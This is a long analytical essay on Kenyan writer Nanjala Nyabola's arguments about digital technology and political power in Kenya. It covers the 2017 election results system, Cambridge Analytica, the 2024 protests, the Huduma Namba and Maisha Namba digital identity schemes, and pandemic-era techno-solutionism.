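# Nanjala Nyabola on digital technology, AI and political power in Africa

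## Kenya's digital politics and Nyabola's 2018 book

Nanjala Nyabola is a Kenyan writer, lawyer and political analyst in Nairobi who writes about what happens when new technology meets an existing political order. She took master's degrees in African studies and in forced migration at Oxford and a law degree at Harvard, according to *Nanjala Nyabola*, a profile by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. She has held research posts at the Overseas Development Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute, and fellowships at Stanford's Digital Civil Society programme and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Much of this work concerns digital rights, which are human rights such as privacy, free expression and access to information applied to digital technology. Her main books are *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* (2018), on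 Kenya; *Travelling While Black* (2020), essays on migration and movement; and *Strange and Difficult Times* (2022), on the Covid-19 pandemic. Her later writing on language, data and the regulation of AI builds on the argument of the first book.

"Analogue politics" in the title of Nyabola's (2018) *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* means the offline politics of parties, ethnicity, class, gender and state power, which she says shapes what happens online. In an interview with the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Britain, also titled *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics*, she described a collision between two sides of Kenya. One took up mobile money and social media unusually quickly. The other resists change because corruption, manipulated elections and a closed political class benefit insiders. The first part of the book covers analogue politics, the second is headed "Digital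 Democracy?", and the third, on the 2017 election, is headed "History Not Learned From".

### From the 2007 violence to Kenyans on Twitter

After the disputed election of December 2007, officials declared the sitting president, Mwai Kibaki, the winner and swore him in after dark. Kenya then saw its worst violence between civilians up to that time. According to Priyanka deSouza's review of the book for the London School of Economics, Nyabola explains that the authorities banned live broadcasts, the Kenyan press censored itself and the foreign press was angry, so Kenyans at home and in the diaspora turned to blogs that had mostly avoided politics until then.

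Ushahidi came out of the same crisis. Its software gathered and mapped reports from members of the public. Ushahidi and M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone that launched in 2007, gave Kenya the nickname "Silicon Savannah". By 2016, according to a figure Nyabola gave to IDS, mobile-money transactions equalled about a third of Kenya's GDP. In a review carried by Almendron, the political scientist Kim Yi Dionne points out that mobile money explains why online appeals for Kenyans who needed medical care raised funds so quickly.

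Nyabola describes similar problems in old and new media. Before 2007 Kenya had gone from one national broadcaster to 178 radio stations in many languages, and the regulator could not listen to them all. Some broadcast hate speech for years, and the International Criminal Court indicted a radio presenter over the post-election violence. She told IDS that the pattern later recurred on WhatsApp and Facebook, where people heard only from those they already agreed with and passed on unchecked claims.

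The book's central community is Kenyans on Twitter, or #KOT, a loose group with a taste for satire. In The Republic's *Colouring inside the Politically Personal*, a Kenyan reviewer who was active in the same scene recalls how the group shamed foreign broadcasters with the hashtag #SomeoneTellCNN. Dionne highlights more serious episodes. Users helped coordinate emergency services during the 2013 terrorist attack on Nairobi's Westgate mall. After the 2015 attack on Garissa University, they shared a photograph of the helicopter that police should have had for the response, which had instead been flying a police official's daughter to a resort city.

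The book's opening case is less flattering to social media, which can spread panic as quickly as it can bring help to a shopping mall. The first sentence is "It began with a rumour", and Business Daily's reviewer describes the case as the part social media played in the fall of Chase Bank, a Kenyan lender.

#MyDressMyChoice, from a later chapter on feminist organising, shows the move from screen to street. Harassment of women in public set it off, and it became a march for women's right to go about unmolested. Nyabola's language in that chapter is strong: if terrorism means violence intended to spread fear, she writes, "by many measures Kenyan women have been terrorised".

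### The argument step by step

Nyabola told IDS that the internet has a "surrogate function", meaning that people use it for whatever their society fails to provide. In Kenya, that was an independent press. She explained in DW Akademie's *Social media is not a substitute for traditional media* (2019) that the government is the largest advertiser in the Kenyan media and withdraws its advertising when coverage becomes too critical. Three prominent journalists lost their jobs in 2016, and one of them, Denis Galava, said on record that the order came from the president's office. The press also faced force during Kibaki's presidency, when thousands of newspapers were burnt in a raid on the Standard group. The security minister, John Michuki, remarked that anyone who rattles a snake can expect a bite.

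People who had no place in that press found one online. In *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics*, an Oxford talk that shares the book's title, Nyabola (2019) discussed women and disabled people in particular, and new communities that cross ethnic and gender lines. Her fullest examples concern women. The book follows three cases of gender-based violence in remote areas, where social media brought publicity and help to victims whom, in her view, a weak court system would otherwise have neglected. She also told IDS about a court challenge to the law against homosexual acts, which the traditional media barely covered and would have treated as a question of morality. Online, Kenyans could discuss it as a matter of human rights and dignity.

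American companies own the platforms, and anyone with money can buy reach on them through advertising, fake accounts or smear campaigns. Women faced more online harassment than men. The state adapted too. Dionne quotes Nyabola's judgment that the authorities used the 2018 Cybercrimes Act largely "to threaten bloggers and netizens" critical of the state. A gentler technique is the smokescreen, in which a government or its friends promote something harmless to draw attention away from something damaging. Nyabola's example is "Githeri Man", a voter photographed in a queue in August 2017 eating githeri, a dish of maize and beans, from a plastic bag. He became a sensation and received a national honour, at a time when people had been asking about ballot stuffing and the killing of the electoral commission's head of technology. Nyabola's account does not establish who, if anyone, planned the craze,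 but it could distract people even if nobody did.

Offline power therefore determines how far online visibility leads to political change. Nyabola writes that a hashtag is "no more a movement than a pencil was" before the digital age, a passage Green (2019) singles out in *Book Review*, a post on Oxfam's development blog. Publicly shaming officials, the favourite tactic of #KOT, works only if users with many followers take up the cause and the officials can feel shame. Kenya's constitution bars public bodies from drawing more than two thirds of their members from one gender. The We Are 52% campaign over this rule began as a hashtag and went on to hold meetings and lobby the state, as Nyabola says an online movement must, but parliament was still in breach when she spoke to IDS.

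Nyabola's argument is not pessimistic about technology, and it allows for some change. Asked by DW Akademie whether technology had empowered Kenyans, she said she was reluctant to put it that way: "I think people use technology." Green notes that many supposedly new tactics continue old ones. Fake news resembles the rumours that politicians have always spread at elections, and crowdfunding resembles *harambee*, the Kenyan custom of pooling money for school fees or funerals. Nyabola found that social media helped people cooperate across ethnic groups but also carried hate speech within them.

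### The 2017 election

The presidential election of 8 August 2017 is the book's main test case. After the bloodshed of 2007, Green writes, optimists "thought that technology could bridge the trust gap". Parliament amended the law to introduce the Kenya Integrated Electoral Management System, or KIEMS. According to the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017), the full judgment in the case that followed the election, the system was meant to register voters biometrically, identify them on election day, and send results from each polling station to the constituency and national tallying centres at the same time. Kenyans still voted on paper, and the electronic system was meant to prevent anyone from altering the figures between the polling station and Nairobi.

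Each polling station recorded its presidential count on a Form 34A, and each constituency compiled these into a Form 34B. Polling staff were supposed to transmit the numbers with a scan of the 34A, so that anyone could check one against the other. The Carter Center (2017), which had more than 100 observers in the country, reported that voting and counting went smoothly but that transmission then broke down. Numbers reached the national centre by text without the scans. Only 30 per cent of the Carter Center's teams at constituency centres saw officials receive scanned forms from every polling station, and in many cases officials blamed poor internet connections. Staff resorted to paper forms. The electoral commission announced the result from the constituency forms without checking them against the polling-station forms, several thousand of which were still outstanding days later.

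The commission declared the incumbent, Uhuru Kenyatta, the winner with 8.2 million votes to Raila Odinga's 6.8 million. Odinga petitioned the Supreme Court, which annulled the election on 1 September by four votes to two. Its brief ruling that day, *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* (2017), cited irregularities and illegalities in the transmission of results. In its later reasons, the majority held that an election is a process and that numbers alone cannot validate it.

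Some retellings go further than the court did, such as Green's reference to "blatant interference in the electronic voting system". The court had ordered the commission to open its servers, but according to Nation's *Key points in Supreme Court presidential petition judgement*, the commission withheld its logs and the servers that contained the forms. The judges said this left them no option but to accept Odinga's claim that either outsiders had got into the system and doctored the data or officials had interfered with it themselves. They inferred this from the commission's refusal to produce evidence, and the Carter Center adds that the court did not find the commission or its staff criminally liable.

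DeSouza concludes from the episode that no amount of technology can replace the intentions of the state. The record supports a slightly narrower conclusion, since part of the breakdown was due to bad connectivity, not intent. The equipment could not make the commission check its forms or open its servers, but it still mattered. Because the law required electronic transmission with scanned forms, a court could identify the missing forms as a breach. #KOT users who photographed results at polling stations could also compare them with the broadcast totals. These problems had consequences only because judges acted on them, and politicians soon pushed back. Kenyatta called the judges crooks, his Jubilee Party tried to amend the election law weeks before the rerun, the opposition stayed out of the October vote, and Kenyatta won it. The hope that a technical system could replace trust returned in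 2019 with Huduma Namba, a national digital identity scheme.

### What Cambridge Analytica did, and what it achieved

Cambridge Analytica was the British political consultancy that became notorious for its use of Facebook data in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Global Voices' *Data and Democracy* (2017) records that Jubilee hired the firm for Kenya's 2017 campaign and that its involvement in Kenyan politics went back to 2013. The article also notes that a supposed leaked memo then circulating as evidence was fake. Nyabola cited local reports that the firm's price was $6 million, compared with a local estimate of $5 million for a presidential candidate's entire run. These are press figures, and no published contract confirms them.

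Mark Turnbull, a Cambridge Analytica director, boasted in an undercover recording that the firm had "staged the whole thing" for Kenyatta. Gabrielle Lynch, Justin Willis and Nic Cheeseman, academics who study African elections, answered in The Conversation's *Claims about Cambridge Analytica's role in Africa* that such boasts were marketing. Before the vote, they had set up Facebook profiles with different backgrounds to see which political messages each received. All of them got the same negative line about Odinga. Most Kenyans were not on Facebook, and radio remained their main source of news. Another company, Harris Media, had made some of the worst videos. The message was also old. In 2007 Odinga's rivals had circulated flyers with his head on the body of Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator.

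This contradicts Nyabola on a point of fact. She told IDS that The Real Raila, an online campaign warning that an Odinga victory would bring anarchy, went only to people who met certain criteria. The Facebook experiment is the better evidence for Facebook because it relied on direct observation. It did not cover WhatsApp, where much of the material travelled, so it does not settle the question for the whole campaign. In *Cambridge Analytica, African Elections and Western Double Standards*, the anthropologist Vito Laterza objected to the dismissal itself. He found it surprising that specialists treated Turnbull's admissions as business as usual, and he called for more investigation. His demand is fair, but it is not evidence that the firm changed votes.

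The sceptics explain Kenyan elections much as Nyabola does. They say candidates win through ethnicity, patronage and credibility, by attending funerals, giving to church building funds and paying school fees. This is analogue politics, and the sceptics apply the idea more strictly than Nyabola does when she discusses Cambridge Analytica. Her wider complaint holds even if the firm changed few votes. She has asked whether Africa is entering an era of digital colonialism, which The Conversation's *How the Nigerian and Kenyan media handled Cambridge Analytica* explains as foreign actors using African countries for their own benefit without regard for citizens' safety or the stability of institutions. Cambridge Analytica fits that description because it was a foreign company working with voters' data in a country with no data protection law, and nobody could have held it liable if its messages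 had led to killings. Nyabola also makes a stronger claim, that the firm tested its methods in Africa before using them in Britain and the United States. The chronology fits for Kenya, where the firm was active in 2013, but it is less well established that the firm carried over specific techniques.

### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers praised the book for similar reasons. DeSouza called it a must-read for researchers and journalists on Kenya, and preferred its thick description to the development industry's usual talk about "tech in Africa". Dionne found it balanced and placed it alongside Zeynep Tufekci's *Twitter and Tear Gas*, a well-known study of the strengths and weaknesses of networked protest. Kenyan reviewers cared about who the book was for. The Republic's critic had feared another academic talking past Kenyans to a Western audience, but was persuaded otherwise. Business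 Daily's reviewer was glad that Kenya was considered important enough to be the centre of attention.

The gaps they noticed are mostly in the evidence. DeSouza wanted to know who the influential "super users" on Twitter were and how they had shaped the conversation. She also wanted more on local-language media, plays and music as rival places for political talk, and a systematic comparison of platforms. The comparison matters because Kenya had roughly one million Twitter users in 2018, against ten to twelve million on WhatsApp, in a population of around 50 million. Nyabola chose Twitter because its conversations are public, and acknowledges that its Kenyan users are urban, educated and concentrated in Nairobi. But if ethnic mobilisation happened mainly in closed WhatsApp groups, a study based on Twitter will tend to find more solidarity across ethnic lines than existed in the country as a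 whole. According to Business Daily, Nyabola called the book descriptive rather than prescriptive. Its case studies do not measure how often online campaigns succeed.

### The 2024 protests as a test

A larger test of the thesis came six years later. In May 2024, President William Ruto's government introduced a Finance Bill that would have taxed everyday goods, including bread and sanitary towels. Young Kenyans used X and TikTok to explain the bill to one another and organise the demonstrations that began in June. In The Standard's *Smart protests*, the research firm Nendo counts more than 25 million posts on three hashtags between 12 June and 1 July. Protests took place in 44 of the country's 47 counties, according to Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025), so the conversation was no longer confined to Nairobi professionals.

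Parliament at first sided with the government, despite 115 dissenting votes. Crisis Group reported that many protesters saw this as a betrayal and called for bigger marches on 25 June. Several protesters were shot that day, and Ruto then withdrew the bill. By 8 August, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had counted 55 dead and at least 32 abductions and arbitrary arrests, and protesters were also demanding a change of leadership.

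Nyabola (2024) wrote *Understanding Kenya's historic protests* while the protests were under way, and said little in it about technology. She traced the anger to public debt that had climbed from 43 per cent of GDP in 2013 to above 70 per cent, to conditions set by the International Monetary Fund, and to an executive that was creating expensive new offices while taxing the poor. She saw a generation refusing the silence its elders had learned under authoritarian rule. She mentioned TikTok once, as the place where legislators show off their cars and houses. Her remedies, none of them digital, were the return of soldiers to barracks, the release of detained protesters, an apology to bereaved families, and a properly constituted electoral commission in good time for the next vote. She did not mention her 2018 thesis, but her account is consistent with it, at a time when others were calling the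 protests a digital revolution.

The state's response also followed the book's pattern, with more money and violence. Amnesty interviewed 31 human rights defenders, nine of whom had received violent threats online during the 2024 protests, and spoke to a man who ran paid campaigns on X. He described a network of about 20 people, each earning 25,000 to 50,000 shillings a day (roughly $190 to $390) to get pro-government messages trending. When #RutoMustGo spread, they responded with #RutoMustGoOn. Young women reported AI-generated pornographic images of themselves. Amnesty, on whose Kenyan board Nyabola has served, attributes at least 128 deaths, 3,000 arrests and more than 83 enforced disappearances to the security forces across the 2024 and 2025 protests. The interior minister denied that the government sanctions harassment or violence. The allegation that the telecoms company Safaricom helped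 police track activists is weaker, since it rests largely on the activists' beliefs, and the company says it shares customer data only lawfully.

Ruto also used softer methods. allAfrica's *Gen Z Uncowed* (2025), a Council on Foreign Relations post, describes an old strategy of incentives for a few and the prospect of brutality for many. Chatham House's *Does President Ruto have the means to appease Kenya's protestors?* (2024) had questioned whether co-opting the opposition, a familiar tool in Kenyan politics, would satisfy a new kind of youth protest. That doubt was partly borne out when young people returned to the streets in 2025.

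Nyabola argued that an online movement needs an offline component, and the 2024 movement had one: people protested in the streets in most of the country, and some were killed. The protests do refute a stricter claim, which she did not make, that online mobilisation cannot beat the state. A movement without a party or an ethnic patron made a president drop his main revenue measure within weeks. The protests fit less well with the book's account of ethnicity and patronage, which proved easier to get around, at least for one summer, than the 2017 chapters suggested. Gedion Onyango of the London School of Economics told the Nordic Africa Institute (2024) that the protests were a win, because young people had shown that they were there and should be heard, but also a loss, because they did not get what they wanted. In CIVICUS's interview *The energy seems to have moved from the streets*, a Kenyan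 activist attributes the movement's loss of momentum to state violence and internal divisions, and says its hopes have shifted to the ballot box. Under the constitution, the next general election is due in August 2027.

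## Digital identity, surveillance and faith in technical fixes, 2019–2021

Kenya launched Huduma Namba in early 2019, less than two years after its electronic results system broke down in the 2017 election. The scheme, formally the National Integrated Identity Management System (NIIMS), was a digital identity system, meaning a state database that gives each resident a number or record for proving identity and obtaining services. Officials promised a "single source of truth" about everyone in the country. Nyabola set out her objections in an October 2020 online conversation with New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (CHRGJ). She called the scheme "layered over a history of exclusion", according to CHRGJ's *Seeing the Unseen*, and she based most of her case on that history.

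### One number for everything

Kenya's Parliament created a single source of truth for identity data in late 2018, through an omnibus bill that also amended dozens of unrelated laws. In information technology, the term means a master copy of the data that every other system checks against. As the judges explained in the High Court of Kenya's *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), the government was to keep one register of all citizens and registered foreigners, give each person a unique number, and bring in the records that other agencies already held. The same system would produce identity cards, passports, driving licences, refugee cards and birth certificates.

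*A Model Governance Framework Analysis of Kenya's Maisha Namba* (Galpin, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials asked people about their birthplace, parents, marital status, education, work, disability and farming, and that registration agents also took fingerprints and a photograph. The government had given itself the legal power to collect much more, including earlobe geometry, iris patterns, voice waves, DNA and GPS coordinates, though it said it would not collect the DNA or the coordinates.

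The state had a reasonable case for Huduma Namba. Mutung'u and Rutenberg (2020) record in *Digital ID and Risk of Statelessness* that officials said Kenyans would no longer have to carry several documents and security agencies could track criminals more easily. Holders of fake papers would have to prove their nationality or stay outside the register. The old registers also needed repair. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, which sued to stop Huduma Namba in 2019, had found in 2007 that the issuing of identity cards was corrupt and discriminatory, and had recommended, among other measures, speeding up an integrated population database.

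Some of the people most at risk were hopeful about the scheme at first. The historian Keren Weitzberg, who observed the registration drives, interviewed many of those involved for *A Single Source of Truth* (2025). The chairman of the Nubian Rights Forum told her that the interior minister, Fred Matiang'i, had personally promised him that the scheme would help undocumented Nubians gain recognition. The UN refugee agency supported the scheme early on because the register would include non-citizens.

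### How the exclusion worked

From 1915 Kenya's colonial government made African men carry the *kipande*, an identity document that held their fingerprints and restricted where they could go. Nyabola explained that independent Kenya formalised this system instead of repealing it, and that each later version kept the fingerprints, the ethnic data and the punishments. The system did not include women until 1978.

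An identity card is compulsory in theory, but officials "vet" applicants from communities they associate with the borders. Many Somali Kenyans have to convince a local chief that they belong. The colonial register gave a code to each recognised tribe but not to the Nubians, many of whom trace their descent to soldiers the British recruited in Sudan. Mutung'u and Rutenberg write that later administrations used the missing code for years to refuse Nubians registration. Registration officers typically ask them for a grandparent's identity card.

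Huduma Namba widened the effect of this refusal. Adults needed an identity card, passport or birth certificate to enrol, so anyone the vetting officials had turned down could not get the new number either. Under the government's draft Huduma Bill, residents would have needed the number to vote, pay tax, register a phone, open a bank account, transfer land, connect electricity, use public healthcare or register a marriage, according to *Huduma Number Ruled Illegal, This Is What Should Be Done* (Okenye, 2021). The harm would also have extended to children, because since 2016 a Kenyan child has needed a birth certificate to attend school, and a parent needs an identity card to register the birth. Nyabola said that some Somali Kenyans had already registered as refugees in their own country because it was the only way to get services.

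Officials planned for the Huduma card to replace the national identity card from December 2021, although most adults needed the old card to get the new one. Kenya loosely modelled its biometric system on India's Aadhaar, which lets a third party vouch for someone without papers. Kenya offered no such option, though only 0.03 per cent of Aadhaar holders had enrolled that way by 2015.

Fingerprint matching can exclude people too. Anand Venkatanarayanan, an Indian security specialist who testified for the Nubian Rights Forum, explained that no two scans of a finger match perfectly, so engineers have to choose how close a match counts as the same person. A 99 per cent threshold lets someone whose fingers have aged or worn down enrol twice, while a much lower one makes the system mistake new applicants for people already on the register and reject them. He argued that no threshold avoids both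 errors.

Nyabola had identified a danger in the scheme's design, but the scheme collapsed before it could do most of the harm she expected. A government spokesman later acknowledged that officials had turned away ten per cent of applicants for lack of documents, though Weitzberg also heard of undocumented people enrolling in areas where citizenship was less contested. The Huduma Bill did not pass, and the state never connected the number to any services.

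Nyabola also complained of the "McKinseyfication" of government, meaning the spread of management consultancy's faith in efficiency, and said that Kenya's 2013 computerised finance system gave little reason to share that faith. She objected that the government had published no cost-benefit analysis and relied on threats, when a useful service ought to attract people by itself. Many participants in 2019 focus groups had registered because they feared losing their phone lines or access to services, which supports her point about threats. The roughly 38 million registrations the government reported are therefore weak evidence of consent.

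Nyabola contrasted the spending on Huduma Namba, which CHRGJ gives as over $6 million, with Kenya's 518 intensive-care beds. The sum was probably far larger, since Weitzberg puts it at more than 10 billion shillings, close to $100 million at the time. That figure makes the comparison much stronger than Nyabola's own did.

Nyabola also asked why Britain could vote to avoid digital identity systems while British companies supplied them to poorer countries, as if they were good enough for the colonised but not the colonisers. Weitzberg resists this reading of Huduma Namba. A French company supplied the registration equipment, but Kenyan leaders wanted the system to strengthen their own state and to reach people whom colonial record-keeping had left out. Both have a point, since the registration was run by chiefs, whose office was inherited from colonial rule, but it was Kenyatta's government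 that wanted a complete database.

### The court cases

The Nubian Rights Forum, a community organisation in Nairobi's Kibera district, petitioned the High Court in February 2019. The Kenya Human Rights Commission, a non-governmental body, and the official rights commission brought parallel cases, and the court heard all three together. Kenyans followed the hearings live and campaigned under #ResistHudumaNamba. The campaign was the kind of online movement Nyabola had said could work, with an organisation behind it and a place offline to press its demands. It also led to her project to translate digital-rights terms into Kiswahili.

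In April 2019 the judges barred the government from making registration compulsory while the case continued. Parliament passed the Data Protection Act, Kenya's first comprehensive privacy law, after the hearings ended but before judgment. The Act created a Data Commissioner and required an impact assessment before any high-risk use of personal data. In the assessment, an agency has to describe what it will do with the data, test whether that is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards.

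In their ruling of 30 January 2020, the judges struck down the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates as intrusive and unnecessary. They accepted the other biometrics, found that the public had had enough time to comment on the law, and let the scheme go ahead if the government first enacted "an appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework".

The Nubians lost on discrimination, their main concern. The judges reasoned that the new law treated Nubians like everyone else, and that if other laws made identity papers hard to get, the petitioners would have to challenge those laws. Yet they accepted that people without papers or with poor fingerprints might face exclusion, and said that regulations must address this. Galpin and colleagues call the discrimination finding a textbook failure to recognise indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule falls hardest on a particular group. Their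 criticism of the reasoning is persuasive, because the fairness of requiring a document depends on how fairly it is issued. But the judges also said that the evidence before them did not show a violation.

The government responded that it had already begun generating numbers and cards, according to Privacy International's *Kenyan Court Ruling on Huduma Namba Identity System*. In October 2020, the government issued regulations without a parliamentary debate, and these still gave people without documents no way to register. The following month, it announced the rollout of the cards.

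The Katiba Institute, which campaigns for the implementation of the constitution, challenged that decision. In the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021), Justice Jairus Ngaah quashed the rollout on 14 October 2021 because the government had not carried out an impact assessment. Officials objected that they had collected the data months before the Data Protection Act existed. The judge replied that the right to privacy came from the constitution, not the Act, and that a state that collected data before legislating to protect it had to accept the consequences. The Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, had opposed the application, so in its first big test her new office sided with the agency it was supposed to regulate. The Court of Appeal later refused to suspend the orders, noting that the government was already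 complying, as reported in The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*.

The Nubians' own appeal stalled. Weitzberg judges that the petitioners made only modest legal gains but clearly won over public opinion. The rulings slowed the state and gave it rules to follow, but did not change who could get an identity card.

### Maisha Namba

William Ruto called Huduma Namba a "complete fraud" after becoming president, then introduced a similar system in November 2023. Maisha Namba, or "life number", combines a number for each person from birth, a new identity card with a chip, a digital version for smartphones and a central population register. His government avoided another mass registration. Adults keep their existing identity number and receive the new card when they apply for an identity card or replace an old one.

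Officials also consulted campaigners, at least at first. In April 2024 Ruto announced the end of vetting, but the guidelines that followed abolished only the vetting committees. Applicants in border and "cosmopolitan" counties still need a chief and a relative to vouch for them with thumbprints, and intelligence officers and criminal investigators screen their applications. Chiefs are personally answerable for people they wrongly approve, which gives them a reason to refuse. Kenyan campaigners say vetting has moved into databases where applicants cannot see or challenge it.

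The system also traces citizenship through family trees, an approach similar to that of Pakistan, whose registration authority advised Kenya. Children of documented parents should then need no further checks at 18. But the system could make the old exclusion permanent for children whose parents never got papers or whose families live on both sides of a border.

Courts temporarily halted the cards. Galpin and colleagues date the lifting of an injunction to February 2024, while Diarra (2026), in *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*, dates the end of the halt to August that year. The rollout has since sped up. According to an official in Ibrahim's (2026) *1.5 million ID cards produced as government digitises 42 million records*, the state produced over 1.5 million national identity cards between January and May 2026. Kihaki, in *PS Kipsang*, reports a target of three million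 by the end of the year. Collection is now an obstacle as well as supply, with about 520,000 finished cards uncollected in June, according to The Star's *The Puzzle of 520,000 uncollected IDs as state struggles with sensitisation* (2026).

The government is also digitising birth registration. Macdonald (2026) reports in *Kenya's digital birth registration platform enrols 270k newborns in two months* that hospitals enrolled 270,000 newborns in that time. The government planned to extend electronic birth notification, linked to Maisha numbers, across hospitals in the public insurance scheme by December, as Macdonald reports in *Kenya targets December rollout of digital birth registration across SHA hospitals* (2026). This could include many children whom the old system missed. It also brings Nyabola's warning closer to being tested, because Maisha Namba, unlike its predecessor, is tied to services.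 In early 2024 civil society groups told Galpin and colleagues that schools already needed the number to enrol a pupil in the national education database.

Kenya's data protection has improved more on paper than in official practice. In November 2023 the immigration department was posting the full names of people whose passports were ready, 18,654 of them in one week, according to *Citizen Data protection anomaly at Ministry of Interior*, a post on the Kenyan technology-policy forum KICTANet. In allAfrica's *Making Data Protection a National Conversation Was My Key Achievement* (2026), Kassait, leaving office after six years, counts getting Kenyans to talk about data protection among her main achievements. She recalled that some institutions answered her office's first letters by asking what the office was.

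### Techno-solutionism and the pandemic

Nyabola's complaint about Huduma Namba is part of her broader argument against techno-solutionism, the belief that supplying technology is the main way to solve social and political problems. She made this argument most fully in 2021, in an interview about COVID-19 with Folashadé Soulé and Camilla Toulmin for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. At the time she directed Advox, the digital rights programme of Global Voices.

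She began by rejecting the phrase "digital transformation" in the first question, saying it puts too much emphasis on technology's capacity to change society and "neglects our own agency in doing this ourselves". The phrase also lets governments avoid uncomfortable questions, such as why a health system is weak. Officials and donors still use it. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Kenya's Digital Transformation Center Enters Phase II With Delivery as the Test* that the centre is starting a new phase with Germany, France, Estonia and the European Union, covering AI, jobs and public systems.

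She also said that many countries had spent large parts of their budgets on technology when paying doctors and nurses would have done more good. Her Kenyan example was the government's promise of a laptop for every child. The laptops did not come, and when schools closed, the children had no way to keep up. This example fits her argument poorly, because children who had received working laptops might have been better off. It is stronger evidence against relying on a promise than against buying technology. Huduma Namba is a better example, because the state did spend the money and people received almost nothing for it. Even so, she gave no evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to hospitals.

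She was enthusiastic about Kenya's vaccination record. Every vaccination centre entered its own data into a shared database, and people received the record on their phones, which most Kenyans already used to reach the internet, and could show it when they travelled. Only 500,000 to 600,000 people had been vaccinated by then, but she called the record a good example of "building technology in context". An elaborate digital identity would have required far more expensive infrastructure, and she did not want a country to spend more on tracking vaccines than on buying them. The record therefore differed from Huduma Namba in that it did one job, used equipment people already had, and cost little relative to the problem.

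A vaccination record kept on a phone is less useful to people who don't have one. Nyabola did not make this point about the record, but later in the interview she pointed out that young women and girls are the least likely members of a family to have a phone. Citing a report by the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, she said women were 20 per cent less likely than men to use the internet, with a gap of 51 per cent in South Asia. Girls who lost their schooling in lockdown often had no internet either, and she feared that moving taxes, identity and licences online would set young women back "by a generation or more".

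She proposed studying how societies and families distribute access, rather than expecting technology to fix unequal access. The GSMA's recommendations for Africa are more practical. In *Africa's digital ID push runs into mobile internet usage gap* (2026), Macdonald reports that it wants governments to address device prices, digital skills, energy supply and rural coverage. Cheaper phones would help many women, but households would still decide who gets to use them.

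### Surveillance and shutdowns

Nyabola also argued that people who give up rights in an emergency rarely get them back. Singapore had promised to keep its contact-tracing data private, then gave the police access to it. Other governments were using tracking data to control migration. She thought it unrealistic to give up privacy and expect to recover it 20 or 30 years later.

Huduma Namba supports her argument here, even though it began before the pandemic. The state collected tens of millions of people's data, including fingerprints, before it had a privacy law. Campaigners defeated the card, but the 2021 ruling ordered a risk assessment and did not order the state to delete the data. Galpin and colleagues think that Maisha Namba may draw on the same database.

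She also argued that many Africans had escaped the worst surveillance because the equipment is expensive and the pandemic had cut government revenue. She called this "the buffer" keeping people safe and warned that it might not last. Her argument is plausible for specialised equipment but weaker for surveillance through administrative databases, which governments can justify and pay for as a public service. Kenya pressed on with its Huduma cards in November 2020, during the revenue slump she described. Mutung'u and Rutenberg explain how such a system can track someone without spy equipment. When a woman adds a child to her health insurance, she also leaves a trace in the identity database, which the interior ministry runs. By 2024 Kenyan security agencies were screening identity applicants through linked records.

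Intimidation can be cheap too. The pro-government network on X that Amnesty described in 2025 would have cost roughly $4,000 to $8,000 a day at the rates its organiser gave. This evidence suggests that a tight budget protects people less than Nyabola hoped, though none of it measures what African governments now spend on cameras, phone interception or AI-based monitoring.

Shutting down a platform is even easier for a government, which only has to order internet providers to do it. In the same interview, Nyabola listed Nigeria's ban on Twitter, social media shutdowns of three weeks in Uganda and six weeks in Tanzania, and another in Chad around the death of its president. She saw them as part of a worldwide authoritarian trend that began before the pandemic, and expected more. Kambua (2026) raises similar worries about Kenya in *Kenya's 2027 Elections Will Test Its Commitment to Digital and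 Media Rights*. A 2025 amendment to the cybercrimes law had let a state committee order providers to block websites without going to court. According to allAfrica's *High Court Nullifies Sections of Cybercrimes Law* (2026), the High Court struck down that power in the summer of 2026 because it violated freedom of expression, the media and religion.

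## Digital rights in Kiswahili and the workers behind ChatGPT, 2020–2024

During the 2019 campaign against Huduma Namba, Nyabola and her colleagues repeatedly lacked Kiswahili words for the rights they were defending and used English ones instead. Kenyans use Kiswahili to talk across ethnic lines, and most do not speak English as a first language. In Jovanovic Padejski's interview *Breaking the Language Barrier on Digital Rights in Africa*, Nyabola said that the same small circle of activists kept talking to one another, and she remembered wondering, "Where is everyone?" She hypothesised that language explained much of the silence, so she organised a translation project and later set out her reasoning in an academic paper.

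### From English-only policy to data extraction

Nyabola's paper *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy* (2024) takes its title from two Kenyan thinkers who wrote about language and power. The novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o argued in *Decolonising the Mind* that colonisers imposed their languages as a central method of rule. Ali Mazrui, a political scientist, thought Kiswahili could be the language of Africa's post-colonial future.

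Nyabola begins with coloniality, a concept she takes from the sociologist Ramón Grosfoguel, meaning the survival of colonial patterns of power and knowledge after colonial rule has ended. In Kenya she sees it in developmentalism, the belief that all societies advance along a single path towards the condition of Europe and North America, and that the right interventions can move them along it. Vision 2030, a government strategy launched in 2008, aims to make Kenya a newly industrialised, middle-income country, partly through digital services. Nyabola complains that politicians have promised development since the 1980s without saying what a developed Kenya would look like, so acquiring technology becomes a goal in itself.

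Her first premise is that Kenya makes and publishes its digital policy in English. Kenyans had to file taxes and apply for driving licences online, but the main government websites had no Kiswahili version, although the constitution makes both languages official. The tax site also required a personal computer, which only 18.2 per cent of people in a national survey owned. Everyone else had to pay for transport to a cybercafe and then pay an attendant to fill in the form, Nyabola said at a March 2022 panel published as *Decolonizing Data, One Language at a Time* (Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues, 2023). She called this a tax on poor people for using public services in a language that was not their own. The Data Protection Act was also available only in English.

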